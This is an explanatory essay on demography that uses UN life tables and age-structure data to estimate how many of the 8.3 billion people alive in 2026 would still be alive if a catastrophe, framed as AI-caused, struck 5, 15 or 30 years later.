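# How many people alive today would still be alive when an AI catastrophe struck

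## Who counts as alive today, and what data does the count need?

Arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence often express the stakes as a death toll. In the worst case, AI systems kill everyone on Earth, which is about 8.3 billion people in 2026. The toll is therefore given as "eight billion deaths", which is right for a catastrophe that happens now. By 2041 or 2056, many of those people would already have died of heart disease, cancer, accidents or old age, and many children would have been born. Estimating how many of today's people a later catastrophe would kill requires both the size of today's population and the fraction still alive by then.

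Some people want this narrower number on moral grounds. On person-affecting views, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who do not exist yet, and may never exist, have no claim to be brought into being. Others do not hold such views but count only living people out of caution, because a case based on billions of existing lives depends on fewer philosophical assumptions than one based on trillions of possible descendants. An obvious objection is that a catastrophe in 2056 would kill a child born in 2040 as surely as it would kill the child's parents. The count does not require settling whose deaths ought to matter, because the number of today's people who will be alive on a given date depends on their ages and on death rates.

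### A village of 100 people

The *present population* is everyone alive at the starting date. Nobody can join this group later, so it can only shrink. If a village has a present population of 100 and 28 of them die over the next 30 years, the other 72 are survivors, and the *surviving share* after 30 years, written S(30), is 0.72. In general, S(t) is the fraction of the present population still alive t years later if no catastrophe has happened before then.

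Meanwhile the villagers have 48 children, two of whom die young. The 46 children alive at year 30 are the *interim-born*. If a catastrophe now kills everyone, it kills 72 + 46 = 118 people, the *exposed population*. The village is invented, but the world's proportions are not wildly different. Using the original 100 as the death toll would overstate deaths among the original villagers and understate total deaths.

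To count survivors, we should subtract only the deaths of people who were alive at the start. The village has had 30 deaths, which brings its population to 100 + 48 − 30 = 118. Two of the dead were not among the original 100, so 72 of the original villagers are still alive. Subtracting all 30 deaths from 100 would give 70, which is too low. The same mistake is easy to make with world statistics, because the yearly total of deaths also includes people born since the start.

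### How a life table works

In a real population, the share who survive depends on how likely people of each age are to die. Demographers list these probabilities in a life table, which has one row for each age x, and calculate the table's other columns from them.

- q(x) is the chance that someone who reaches age x dies before age x + 1. For the world in 2026 it is 2.59% in the first year of life, drops to 0.06% around age 12, and then climbs for the rest of life.
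- l(x) is the number of survivors at age x out of a starting group of newborns, often 100,000 and here 100. Each row comes from the one before: l(x + 1) = l(x) × (1 − q(x)).
- L(x) is the number of person-years that the group lives between ages x and x + 1. Those who survive the year contribute a full year each, and those who die contribute about half a year on average. (Half is too much for infants, most of whose deaths come early in the first year.)
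- e(x) is life expectancy at age x, the average number of years still ahead of someone who has got that far. It is the sum of L from age x upwards, divided by l(x).

These are some rows for the world in 2026, both sexes together, at the death rates that the United Nations projects for that year:

| Age x | q(x) | l(x), of 100 newborns | L(x), person-years | e(x), years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.59% | 100 | 97.7 | 73.8 |
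| 15 | 0.08% | 95.7 | 95.7 | 62.0 |
| 30 | 0.16% | 93.9 | 93.8 | 48.0 |
| 60 | 1.03% | 83.1 | 82.7 | 21.7 |
| 70 | 2.41% | 71.0 | 70.1 | 14.5 |
| 80 | 5.86% | 49.0 | 47.6 | 8.5 |

Of 100 newborns, about 96 reach age 15, 83 reach 60, 71 reach 70 and 49 reach 80. In the row for age 60, 83.1 of the 100 are still alive, and 1.03% of them, a little under one person, die within the year. That leaves a little over 82 at age 61. Together, the group lives about 82.7 years between ages 60 and 61.

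The chance that someone already aged x lives another n years is l(x + n) divided by l(x). About 89.1 of the 100 newborns reach 50 and 49.0 reach 80, so a 50-year-old's chance of reaching 80 is 49.0 / 89.1, or 55%. A 20-year-old has a 94% chance of reaching 50. The surviving share is the average of these ratios over everyone alive today.

Subtracting a person's age from life expectancy at birth underestimates how many years they have left. With a life expectancy at birth of 73.8, this method gives a 60-year-old about 14 more years, while the table gives nearly 22. The gap arises because life expectancy at birth includes people who died in infancy, youth and middle age, whom the 60-year-old has already outlived.

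### Period and cohort tables

The table above is a *period life table*, which applies the death rates of one calendar year to a hypothetical group of newborns as they age. Real newborns will face the rates of later years as they grow older. A child born in 2026 turns 80 in 2106, but the 5.86% in the last row is for people who are 80 in 2026.

A *cohort life table* follows the people born in one year through the death rates they actually experience. For those born in 1976, q(50) comes from 2026, q(51) from 2027, and so on. Rates for past years are estimates, and those for later years have to be projections.

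The two kinds of table diverge whenever mortality changes. In 1950 the world's period life expectancy at birth was 46.4 years. People born that year have lived a good deal longer than that on average, because death rates fell through most of their lives. The pandemic opened the same gap much faster. The United Nations (2024) put life expectancy at 70.9 years during the pandemic and at 73.3 years in 2024. The lower figure is how long babies would live on average if the pandemic's death rates lasted forever, so the change doesn't mean that babies born in 2021 lost two years of life and then regained them.

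In principle, the cohort table is the right one for a catastrophe decades away. A period table gives the answer if medicine does not improve. The choice between them matters more the further away the catastrophe is.

### The people alive in 2026

The life table is half of what the count needs. The other half is the age structure, since a population of 8.3 billion pensioners would dwindle much faster than 8.3 billion schoolchildren. The UN's age groups for 1 July 2026, as republished by Visic, in *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*, add up as follows:

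| Age | People (millions) | Share of world |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 1,999 | 24.1% |
| 15–29 | 1,901 | 22.9% |
| 30–44 | 1,754 | 21.1% |
| 45–64 | 1,766 | 21.3% |
| 65–79 | 706 | 8.5% |
| 80 and over | 174 | 2.1% |

The world population is 8.30 billion. It grows by less than 1% a year, so moving the date of the count from July to December changes little. The median age is 31.1 years, and 10.6% of people are 65 or older. More than two thirds of people are under 45, and even at 45 the chance of dying within the year is about a third of one percent. The largest five-year age group is 10 to 14, with 689 million people. There are only 642 million children under 5, because births have been falling.

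Countries differ widely from the average. About 50 countries and territories have a median age of 21 or less, and a similar number have one of 42 or more, according to *Population Age Structures of Countries* (2026), an IPS article by Joseph Chamie, a former director of the UN Population Division. Africa has a median age of 19.5 and a life expectancy at birth of about 65 years, compared with 43.1 and about 80 in Europe. Young people therefore live disproportionately where death rates are high.

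Applying a single world life table to everyone alive today slightly overstates the survival of young people, before any allowance for medical progress. The UN makes that table by adding up deaths and person-years across countries at each age, so the death rate at 60 reflects where 60-year-olds live now, which is largely China, Europe and North America. When today's 15-year-olds reach 60, a larger share of 60-year-olds will live in Africa, where death rates are higher. Calculating survival country by country avoids this error.

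### World Population Prospects 2024

Both halves of the count come from one source, the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), which gives figures by sex and single year of age for every year up to 2100. It is still the latest revision, and in October 2026 the UN Population Division listed it, the twenty-eighth edition, as its flagship report. Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) notes that the UN has updated the dataset every two years, so a new revision might have been due in 2026, but Visic expects the next one in July 2027.

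The raw material consists of 1,910 national censuses taken between 1950 and 2023, 3,189 sample surveys, and records of births and deaths, for 237 countries or areas, according to the QoG Data Finder, a data catalogue at the University of Gothenburg. The UN Population Division's *Methodology of the United Nations population estimates and projections* (2024) explains how demographers turn this into a continuous series. For each country they start with the population by age and sex on 1 January 1950 and move it forward one year at a time. Everyone who survives the year becomes a year older, new births enter at age zero, and net migration goes in at the end of the year. This is the *cohort-component method*, and it rests on a piece of bookkeeping:

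population next year = population this year + births − deaths + net migration

When the running total doesn't match a census, the analysts revise the births, deaths or migration, or sometimes the starting population, and run the calculation again. They make migration sum to zero for the world as a whole, so the world behaves like the closed village. The method also follows each birth cohort through changing death rates, so the projections already include the cohort survival that a period table lacks.

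The estimates stop at 1 January 2024. Everything after that is projection, including the 8.30 billion for 2026.

The UN Population Division projects each country's life expectancy, then works out death rates by age. Historically, life expectancy has risen slowly while very low, quickly once a country got childhood infections under control, and slowly again once most of the remaining deaths came from the diseases of old age. A statistical model fits this curve to each country's history and draws on other countries' data where that history is uninformative. It produces 10,000 possible paths for female life expectancy, and a second model derives the male paths from the gap between the sexes. At the top of the range, the first model allows gains of roughly an eighth of a year per calendar year. The Division left the pandemic years out of the fitting and assumed that every country returned to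 its earlier track in 2024.

The UN also produces 2,000 paths per country for fertility, the average number of children per woman. Its central projection, the *medium scenario*, combines the mean fertility path, the mean life expectancy path and the median for migration.

The 2024 revision has thirteen fixed scenarios, including the medium one. Eight of them differ only in fertility. In the high and low scenarios, for example, women average half a child more or fewer than in the medium scenario from 2034 onwards, with smaller differences before then. Fertility has almost no effect on the surviving share, because babies born after 2026 do not change how many of today's people stay alive. They matter only for the interim-born. The other five scenarios change mortality, migration or some combination, but mortality always follows either the medium path or death rates frozen at their 2024 level.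 No scenario covers a medical breakthrough or a lasting deterioration.

For 120 countries, the UN Population Division based its death rates directly on death records or estimates that it judged reliable enough. For the other 117 it used model life tables, which are standard age patterns of mortality fitted to whatever is known locally. In nine countries the tables were fitted only to the death rate of children under five, and the model supplied the rates for all other ages. Data on adult deaths are generally scarcer and older than data on child deaths, which is a problem here because most deaths in the present population over a few decades will be of adults. At the oldest ages, people often misstate their age, which tends to make recorded mortality too low, and the analysts correct for this case by case.

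The headcount is also uncertain. India last completed a census in 2011 and was only beginning a new one in 2026, and Nigeria's last census dates from 2006–07 (Engelman, 2026, *Demographic and Contraceptive Research Technology and Education to Support Sustainable Population Dynamics*). Those two countries hold about a fifth of the present population. The UN's published prediction intervals leave out uncertainty about the starting population and current death rates. The World Health Organization's life tables are not a fully independent check, because for almost all countries they use population estimates from the same UN revision (WHO, 2024).

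If the UN has missed 2% of people at every age, the estimated number of survivors will be 2% too low, but the estimated share of people alive today who survive until the catastrophe will be unchanged. Errors in the age structure or in adult death rates can change that share.

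## How many of them will still be alive in 5, 15 and 30 years?

If death rates stayed at their 2026 levels, about 7.98 billion of the people alive today (96%) would still be alive in 2031, 7.22 billion (87%) in 2041 and 5.81 billion (70%) in 2056. Death rates will probably keep falling, and the UN's medium scenario implies a 2056 figure closer to 6.0 billion.

### Combining the ages with the life table

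The calculation goes through the population one age at a time, works out what fraction of each age will live another t years, and adds up the survivors:

S(t) = [ Σ N(a) × L(a + t) / L(a) ] ÷ Σ N(a)

N(a) is the number of people now aged a. L is the person-years column of the life table, so L(a + t) / L(a) is the chance that someone now aged a is still alive t years later. Σ means "add up over all ages", so the bottom of the fraction is the present population, 8.30 billion.

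The formula uses L rather than l(x), the number alive at an exact birthday, because people who give their age as 40 are anywhere between 40 and 41, and L averages over that range. L works the same way for wider age groups, such as the five-year groups in the population figures that Visic republishes.

For example, 554 million people are aged 40 to 44. In the 2026 life table, an average of 91.5% of newborns are still alive at those ages. In thirty years, the people now aged 40 to 44 will be 70 to 74, and the average for those ages is 66.4%.

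0.664 / 0.915 = 0.726

554 million × 0.726 = 402 million

So 402 million of them live to 2056 and 152 million do not. The same steps for every age group, with death rates frozen at their 2026 levels, give this table:

| Age now | People now (millions) | Alive after 5 years | Alive after 15 years | Alive after 30 years | Share alive after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 642 | 637 | 632 | 618 | 96% |
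| 5–9 | 668 | 665 | 658 | 642 | 96% |
| 10–14 | 689 | 686 | 677 | 658 | 95% |
| 15–19 | 666 | 662 | 652 | 628 | 94% |
| 20–24 | 629 | 624 | 614 | 583 | 93% |
| 25–29 | 605 | 601 | 588 | 546 | 90% |
| 30–34 | 596 | 590 | 574 | 515 | 86% |
| 35–39 | 605 | 597 | 574 | 488 | 81% |
| 40–44 | 554 | 545 | 514 | 402 | 73% |
| 45–49 | 491 | 480 | 441 | 302 | 62% |
| 50–54 | 463 | 447 | 393 | 218 | 47% |
| 55–59 | 433 | 411 | 338 | 132 | 30% |
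| 60–64 | 380 | 351 | 260 | 57 | 15% |
| 65–69 | 296 | 263 | 164 | 14 | 5% |
| 70–74 | 243 | 203 | 95 | 2 | 1% |
| 75–79 | 167 | 125 | 36 | 0 | 0% |
| 80 and over | 174 | 91 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Everyone | 8,301 | 7,980 | 7,222 | 5,807 | 70% |

Almost everyone now under 30 will still be alive in 2056, and almost nobody now over 65 will be. Survival is uncertain for people now in their forties and fifties. Someone now aged 50 to 54 has slightly less than an even chance of living that long.

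With separate life tables for each sex, 72% of women and 68% of men survive the 30 years. The combined total is 5.80 billion, compared with 5.81 billion from a single table for both sexes, so using one table loses almost no accuracy.

### Why the losses speed up

Repeating the calculation for other dates gives the whole curve. The last two columns cover the period since the date in the row above. The *mortality hazard* is the rate at which people still alive die, in percent per year.

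| Years from 2026 | Survivors (billions) | Surviving share | Deaths per year (millions) | Mortality hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.98 | 96% | 64 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 7.62 | 92% | 72 | 0.9% |
| 15 | 7.22 | 87% | 80 | 1.1% |
| 20 | 6.78 | 82% | 88 | 1.3% |
| 30 | 5.81 | 70% | 98 | 1.6% |
| 40 | 4.73 | 57% | 107 | 2.0% |
| 50 | 3.60 | 43% | 113 | 2.7% |

The curve starts shallow because today's population is young, and steepens because the group ages with no births to keep it young. The chance of dying within the year is 0.24% at age 40 and at least doubles with every ten years of age until 80.

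The group's death rate rises much more slowly than any one person's, taking more than twenty years to double, because the oldest people, who have the highest death rates, die first. The median age of people alive today is 31. Among those still alive in 2056 it would be about 53, an increase of only 22 years over 30 years.

Yearly deaths among people alive today will rise as the group ages, so extending the first five years in a straight line overstates how many will be alive later. Losing 64 million people a year for 30 years would leave 6.4 billion alive, nearly 600 million too many. Estimates that assume a constant hazard have a similar problem, which matters for estimating the harm of delay. At 2026 death rates, yearly deaths would level off at about 114 million in the 2070s and early 2080s, then decline because fewer people would be left in the group. Half of the present population would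 be dead after about 45 years.

Over time, the deaths shift toward people who are younger today. Of the 321 million people who die in the first five years, 62% are already 65 or older today. The most deaths, 42 million, are among people now aged 75 to 79. Over the full 30 years, 2.49 billion people die. People now 65 or older account for only 35% of those deaths, because there are only 880 million of them today. People now aged 45 to 64 account for 42%. In the last five years before 2056, the most deaths, 79 million, are among people now aged 55 to 59.

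People under 45 today make up more than two thirds of the population but account for 14% of the deaths in the first five years and 23% over 30 years. Most of these later deaths still occur in old age. The United Nations expects more than half of all deaths worldwide to occur at age 80 or over by the late 2050s, compared with 17% in 1995.

If a catastrophe struck in 2031, about 320 million of the 8.3 billion people alive today, or less than 4%, would already have died. By 2056, that number would be 2.5 billion.

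### Reading the survivors off the UN projection

A second way to count survivors needs no life table. The people alive in mid-2026 who will still be alive 30 years later are those aged 30 and over in the projected population for mid-2056, since anyone younger will have been born after mid-2026. Likewise, the survivors after 5 years are those aged 5 and over in 2031, and the survivors after 15 years are those aged 15 and over in 2041.

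Reading survivors off the age structure works for the world because nobody migrates to or from it, but migration can make the result badly wrong for a single country. Qatar has 3.17 million people, nearly five times as many as in 2000, by Visic's figures. Its median age is 33.4, so about 1.6 million people there are at least 33, but the whole country had only about 640,000 people in 2000. The method would suggest that well over 200% of the people who lived in Qatar in 2000 are still alive there.

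In the medium scenario, the world has about 9.66 billion people in mid-2050. A table in *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu, 2024) lists 3,251 million of them as under 25 and 2,613 million as under 20. That leaves 638 million aged 20 to 24, of whom about a fifth, or 128 million, will be 24. These 24-year-olds were born in the year before mid-2026, so they are part of the present population. Subtracting them from the under-25s leaves 3,123 million people born since mid-2026.

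9,660 million − 3,123 million = about 6,540 million

In the medium scenario, 6.54 billion of today's people, or 78.8%, are alive after 24 years. With death rates frozen at their 2026 levels, the life table gives 6.41 billion, or 77.2%, which is about 135 million fewer. *When will the world reach 9 billion people?*, from populationclock.pages.dev, gives a different 2050 world population, 9.64 billion, which would lower the medium scenario's share to 78.5%.

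The medium scenario has more survivors because it assumes death rates fall as each generation ages, as a cohort life table does. The frozen calculation uses a period life table, which holds death rates constant.

Over 24 years, the improvement prevents about 7% of the deaths in the frozen calculation. It matters less at first, since death rates have had little time to fall, and more later on. If the fraction of deaths prevented grows roughly in proportion to time, it is about 1.5% by 2031, 4.5% by 2041 and 9% by 2056. That gives the following estimates:

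| Date | Death rates frozen at 2026 levels | UN medium scenario (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 7.98 billion (96%) | 7.98 billion (96%) |
| 2041 | 7.22 billion (87.0%) | 7.27 billion (87.5%) |
| 2056 | 5.81 billion (70%) | 6.0 billion (72–73%) |

The proportionality is approximate, so the last digit of the 2041 and 2056 estimates is not very reliable, but the overall pattern is more reliable. Medical progress at the pace the UN expects makes no visible difference to the count after five years and adds roughly 200 million survivors after thirty. A faster change in death rates, for better or worse, could change the count by more.

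The gap between the two columns also reflects the net effect of two opposing factors. Falling death rates raise the medium scenario's figure, while the UN's separate projections for each country lower it, because the world table slightly overstates how many young people survive.

### Nigeria and Japan

A single world life table can hide large differences between countries, such as those between Nigeria and Japan. Visic's *Nigeria Population Pyramid (2026)* gives Nigeria's population as 242 million, with 40% under 15 and 3% aged 65 or older. Its median age is 18.3. Japan has 122 million people, with 11% under 15 and 30% aged 65 or older, and a median age of 50.2.

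If Nigeria and Japan both had the world's death rates, 84% of people now living in Nigeria would still be alive in 30 years, compared with 49% in Japan. But Nigeria has the lowest life expectancy at birth in the world, at 55.0 years according to the UN, and Japan has one of the highest.

*Cost-utility analysis of antihypertensive medications in Nigeria* includes a life table for Nigerians over 40, based on fairly old data. It shows that 1.37% of people aged 40 to 44 die each year, about 15 times the rate in the *Abridged Life Tables for Japan 2024* from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. The ratio falls to about six at ages 60 to 64 and a little under four at ages 80 to 84. A 40-year-old has a 46% chance of reaching 70 in Nigeria, compared with 77% in the world as a whole and 89% in Japan.

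The Nigerian table comes from an old source and starts at age 40, so it leaves out most Nigerians. We can estimate death rates for younger people from life expectancy at birth. If we assume that one newborn in ten dies before the age of five, about 0.42% of people must die each year between the ages of 5 and 40 to give a life expectancy of 55.0 years. Combined with the table's rates for older people, these rates imply about 2.8 million deaths in Nigeria in 2026. This is close to the 2.78 million implied by the UN's projections of 7.71 million births and a natural increase of 4.93 million.

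With these rates, about 164 million of Nigeria's 242 million people (68%) are still alive after 30 years. The world table gives 203 million, which is 39 million too many. Much of the difference comes from the young. About 13% of Nigerians now under 15 die within 30 years, compared with 4% in the world table and 1% in Japan.

For Japan, broad age groups are enough. The median age puts half of the population above about 50, so roughly 39% of people are between 15 and 50, and 20% are between 50 and 64. The official death rates for 2024 then give:

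| Age now | Share of Japan's population | Share of the group alive after 30 years | Contribution to S(30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 11% | 99% | 11% |
| 15 to 50 | 39% | 92% | 36% |
| 50 to 64 | 20% | 51% | 10% |
| 65 and over | 30% | 3% | 1% |

The total is about 58%. This method spreads people evenly within the younger age groups, which is crude but adds little error. The exact ages of the over-65s hardly matter, since nearly all of them will have died by 2056. 2024 was also a typical year to use. *Japan Average Life Expectancy Rises in 2025* reports that life expectancy in Japan rose only slightly in 2025, to 81.35 years for men and 87.33 for women.

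| | Nigeria | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 18.3 | 50.2 |
| Chance that a 40-year-old reaches 70 | 46% | 89% |
| S(30) with the world's death rates | 84% | 49% |
| S(30) with the country's own death rates | 68% | 58% |

The shares of people still alive in Nigeria and Japan differ by 35 percentage points with a single life table, but by only 10 points with each country's own table, because Nigeria's youth and Japan's low death rates largely offset each other. The people who die in Japan are overwhelmingly past 50 today, while those who die in Nigeria include some 13 million of today's children.

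These figures assume that death rates stay constant, but Nigeria's have more room to fall. The UN expects life expectancy there to reach 58.5 years by 2050, which would raise the surviving share above 68%.

### A tempting shortcut

The answer is much quicker to find for a *stationary population*, where the number of births each year and the death rate at every age never change, and nobody migrates. Its size and age structure then stay constant too. In such a population, the share of people who will still be alive in t years equals the share who are older than t. If 60% are over 30, then 60% will live at least another 30 years.

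The demographer James Vaupel called this result Carey's equality in a 2009 paper, *Life Lived and Left*, after James Carey, an entomologist who worked with fruit flies caught in the wild. Carey could not tell how old the flies were, but he could record how long they lived after capture. In a stationary population, the distribution of those remaining lifespans is the same as the distribution of the flies' ages at capture.

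The proof is short. With B births a year, the number of people aged a is N(a) = B × L(a), where L is now counted per newborn. Put that into the top of the formula for S(t):

Σ B × L(a) × L(a + t) / L(a) = B × Σ L(a + t)

The L(a) terms cancel, and the sum that remains is the number of people aged t or over. Dividing by the whole population gives the equality. Life tables and stationary populations are so closely linked that the Japanese ministry's life tables label the person-years columns "stationary population".

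The projection method gives a proof without algebra. After t years, the survivors of today's population are exactly the people aged t or over. In a stationary population, the number of people in that age group is the same every year, so the number of survivors equals the number of people aged t or over today.

It would be very convenient if this worked for the real world, because anyone with a table of ages could then skip the life table altogether. It does not work:

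| t | Share alive after t years (2026 death rates) | Share now aged t or over |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 96% | 92% |
| 15 years | 87% | 76% |
| 30 years | 70% | 53% |
| 50 years | 43% | 26% |

At 30 years the shortcut is wrong by 17 percentage points, or 1.4 billion people.

It fails because past population growth has made the world young. Around 363,000 babies are born every day in 2026, by Visic's figures, or about 132 million a year. If that many had been born every year for the past century, with 2026 death rates throughout, the world would have 9.8 billion people rather than 8.3 billion. It would have slightly fewer people under 30 than it does now, but nearly 1.9 billion aged 65 or over, compared with the actual 880 million. Today's old people come from much smaller generations, born when the world had far fewer parents, and death rates were higher for most of their lives.

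In that imaginary stationary world, 61% of people would be over 30, and the same share would live another 30 years. The real world's population is younger, so fewer people are over 30 (53%) and more have at least 30 years left (70%).

Today's young age structure also accounts for 79% of the increase in world population through 2054, or about 1.4 billion people, according to UN text on Baselight, a data-sharing site. Large generations are still growing into ages that only small ones have reached so far.

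The shortcut is even less accurate in Nigeria, where 31% of people are 30 or older but about 68% will live another 30 years. In Japan its estimate is too high, because births have been falling for decades and the country is older than a stationary population would be. A little over 70% of Japan's people are past 30, but only about 58% will be alive in 30 years.

The error for the whole world should shrink as growth slows. The number of children under five peaked at 698 million in 2017, according to Liu, and in the medium scenario it falls to about 656 million in 2050. By then, 66% of the world's people will be 25 or older, up from 60% today. In a stationary population with 2026 death rates, the share would be 68%.

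## How much could better medicine or a disaster change the surviving share?

Better medicine can raise the surviving share only by saving people who would otherwise have died. If nobody died from tomorrow on, the share would be 100% at every date. That is 4 percentage points higher after five years, 13 after fifteen and 30 after thirty than if 2026 death rates continued, and any real medical advance would add less. A disaster could lower the share by far more than medicine could raise it, since in principle it could kill nearly everyone.

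### What the UN expects

The United Nations expects world life expectancy at birth to rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to about 77.4 in 2054. That is a little under half the pace since 1995, because most of the deaths left to prevent are in old age. If the death rate at every age fell by about 1% a year, life expectancy would rise by roughly the amount the UN projects.

The UN also attributes 19% of world population growth through 2054, or about 340 million people, to falling death rates. Some of those people have not been born yet, so the number of extra survivors among people alive today must be smaller. The estimate of roughly 200 million by 2056 is consistent with that limit.

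The United Nations publishes 80% and 95% prediction intervals based on 2,000 simulated futures for each country. The simulations draw on ordinary past variation, excluding the pandemic years, and the model makes no extra allowance for life expectancy rising or falling in many countries at once. Independent errors in different countries largely cancel in a world total. The effects of a pandemic or a cure for ageing would not, so the world intervals are a poor guide to either.

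The projections also rely heavily on judgement. The analysts thought the model's long-run results were too optimistic for 56 countries and territories, including Nigeria, and too pessimistic for 24, including Japan, so they adjusted those results towards the experience of leading countries in the same region. They also assumed that in countries with serious HIV epidemics, treatment would reach at least 90% of infected adults by 2050, so the medium scenario already depends on decades of uninterrupted treatment.

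### Britain's two life expectancies

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes period and cohort tables side by side, which makes it easy to see how much expected progress is worth. These figures come from ONS's *Past and projected period and cohort life tables* (2026):

| | Period table | Cohort table | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy of a girl born in 2024 | 83.3 | 90.2 | 6.9 |
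| Life expectancy of a boy born in 2024 | 79.4 | 86.9 | 7.5 |
| Further years for a woman aged 26 in 2026 | 58.0 | 62.6 | 4.6 |
| Further years for a man aged 26 in 2026 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 4.9 |

The seven-year gap is consistent with the UN's expected progress adding only two or three percentage points to the world's surviving share by 2056, because most of the seven years are gained much later. The ONS assumes that death rates up to age 90 will eventually fall by 1.1% a year. At that pace they are 10% lower after ten years, 28% after thirty and 59% after eighty. A girl born in 2024 gets most of the benefit in her eighties and nineties, long after 2056.

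The ONS also publishes a low variant, in which the long-run improvement is 0.5% a year, and a high variant, in which it is 1.9%. It raised the high figure from 1.5% in the previous edition because future mortality is so uncertain. Applied to the whole world from 2026, improvements of 0.5%, 1.1% and 1.9% a year give 30-year surviving shares of about 71%, 73% and 75%. The lowest and highest shares differ by 300 million people. That range probably represents ordinary uncertainty about medical progress fairly well, although British statisticians chose the rates for Britain.

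### Do other sources agree about today's death rates?

The Global Burden of Disease study, a large academic project, estimates mortality separately from the UN, using its own statistical model. In *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates* (2025), the GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators put life expectancy in 2023 at 76.3 years for women and 71.5 for men. The midpoint, 73.9, is about half a year above the UN's figure for 2024. The WHO's estimate for 2023 is 73.3, according to Naharnet's *Life expectancy almost back to pre-Covid levels, says WHO* (2026).

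A one-year change in world life expectancy corresponds to a change of about 7% in death rates at every age, which changes the 30-year surviving share by about one percentage point. A half-year disagreement about life expectancy therefore changes the share by about half a point.

The sources differ more on particular ages and regions. The GBD collaborators now estimate that death rates among children aged 5 to 14 in sub-Saharan Africa were 87% higher, on average, than they estimated in their previous edition, and that rates among people aged 50 and over in the region were 13% lower. The first revision hardly affects the count because so few children of that age die. If death rates at ages 5 to 14 were 87% higher across the world, about 5 million more of today's children in that age group would die by 2031, which is 0.06% of the present population. Errors at older ages matter more, but cutting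 death rates by 13% for everyone in the world aged 50 and over would still raise the 30-year share by less than two percentage points.

### Halving and doubling every death rate

A cruder test is to multiply every death rate by the same number, k, and see what happens. A person's chance of surviving a period depends on the mortality hazard added up over that period:

chance of surviving = e^(−total hazard)

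If every death rate is k times as high, so is the total hazard:

new chance = e^(−k × total hazard) = (old chance)^k

If all death rates halve, each age group's chance of surviving becomes its square root, and if they double, it is squared. At 2026 rates, 72.6% of people now aged 40 to 44, or 402 million, would live another 30 years. With death rates halved, 85.2% would (the square root of 0.726), or 472 million. With death rates doubled, 52.7% would (0.726 squared), or 292 million.

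The same steps for all age groups give the following results:

| Change to every death rate from 2026 | Alive in 2031 | Alive in 2041 | Alive in 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut by 90% | 8.26 billion (99.6%) | 8.14 billion (98%) | 7.70 billion (93%) |
| Halved | 8.13 billion (98%) | 7.64 billion (92%) | 6.53 billion (79%) |
| No change | 7.98 billion (96%) | 7.22 billion (87%) | 5.81 billion (70%) |
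| Doubled | 7.72 billion (93%) | 6.63 billion (80%) | 4.93 billion (59%) |

Halving death rates would prevent 46% of the deaths before 2031 but only 29% of those before 2056, because many of the people saved would die a few years later. Someone now in their late sixties has a 5% chance of living to 2056 at current rates and would have only a 22% chance at half those rates. About half of the extra survivors in 2056 would be people now aged 45 to 64.

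Halving every death rate overnight would also be an enormous change by historical standards. The GBD collaborators estimate that the world's age-adjusted death rate fell by 66.6% between 1950 and 2023, or about 1.5% a year. At that pace, a halving takes 46 years.

A single cure would raise the surviving share much less. Suppose a disease causes a tenth of deaths at every age, and a perfect treatment reaches everyone tomorrow. Then k is 0.9, and the share still alive after 30 years rises by 1.4 percentage points, or about 120 million people. The share still alive in 2031 rises by only about 0.3 points.

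### COVID-19 as a test case

The pandemic was the largest recent shock to world mortality. According to the United Nations, life expectancy fell from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.9 at the height of the pandemic. The WHO's figures, as reported by Naharnet, show a similar fall, from 73.4 to 71.5. By the conversion above, the UN's drop of 1.7 years corresponds to death rates about 12% higher at every age.

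The WHO estimated in 2022 that the Covid-19 pandemic had caused 14.9 million more deaths in 2020 and 2021 than expected without it. That was about 0.2% of the people alive when it began, or roughly three months of ordinary deaths. A pandemic on the same scale starting tomorrow would lower the surviving share in 2031 by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Its effect would then fade, because COVID-19 mostly killed older people. If 15 million people now aged 75 to 79 died in a new pandemic, about 3 million of them would otherwise have been alive in 2041, and almost none in 2056. Even if death rates stayed 12% higher for the whole 30 years, the surviving share in 2056 would be about 1.6 percentage points lower.

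### Could AI lengthen lives before a catastrophe?

AI might improve medicine before it causes any catastrophe. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

The forecast is about research, but we can convert it into death rates. These have historically fallen by 1.5% a year, and at that pace 50 years of progress would cut them by 53% and 100 years by 78%. On the very generous assumption that the whole gain reaches everyone on Earth in 2036 and nothing changes before then, about 89% to 91% of people alive today would still be alive in 2041, compared with 87% at current death rates. In 2056, the share would be 77% to 84%, compared with 70%. The share for 2031 would not change.

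Actual patients get new drugs much more slowly than that. One of the better-known examples is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed with generative AI to treat a disease that scars the lungs. A trial published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025 gave 71 patients either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity improved by about 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by about 20 on the placebo. This is encouraging, but 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug extends lives, and it needs larger trials before wide use. Even if it works, one drug for one uncommon disease would barely change the world's death rates.

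The philosopher Nick Bostrom also expects medical gains to come slowly around the time when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, becomes possible. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that many medical innovations have to go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach enough people to noticeably affect mortality. Other benefits of AI could arrive sooner, but they would do little to change average death rates, because most deaths today come from age-related and other medical problems.

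Bostrom allows for a medical breakthrough, especially a treatment for ageing, and thinks it more plausible if AGI is still several decades away. In one of his test cases, mortality drops to 1 in 1,400 a year, about the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. If everyone had that death rate from now on, 98% of people alive today would survive to 2056.

But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence. This is a gap, since he says a breakthrough could push the best launch date back considerably. He treats safety research in far more detail, with separate rates of progress for each stage of development. The missing probability matters less for the surviving share. A one-in-five chance of the largest gain considered above, a 78% cut in death rates in 2036, would raise the expected share in 2056 by just under three percentage points.

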